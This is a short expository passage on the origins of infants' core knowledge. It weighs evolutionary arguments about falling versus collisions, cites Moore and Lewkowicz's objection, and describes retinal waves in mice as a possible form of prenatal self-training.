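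Evolution may favour innate knowledge because learning takes time and mistakes can be fatal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as a reason to expect such knowledge of things that have stayed constant throughout evolution and matter for survival. Falling fits that description better than launching does. A young animal could die while learning about cliffs, but it might lose very little by taking six months to learn about collisions. An innate sensitivity to launches could still have been useful indirectly, for example by helping infants find hands, as mover events helped Ullman and colleagues' program to do.

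In *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) object that calling core knowledge a product of evolution doesn't explain how it develops in each infant. Research on mice suggests one way it could develop. Before a mouse first sees, cells in its retina produce waves of activity that resemble the visual patterns it will later experience when it moves forward. Spelke suggests that these waves might create or sharpen the ability to perceive depth.

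If so, the brain may train itself on patterns it generates before birth, much as engineers might train a network on artificial video before showing it the real world. The resulting ability would be built in, because it would exist before the animal had seen anything, but it would have come from a process very like learning. Researchers don't yet know whether the developing brain also generates patterns that could prepare it to perceive collisions.
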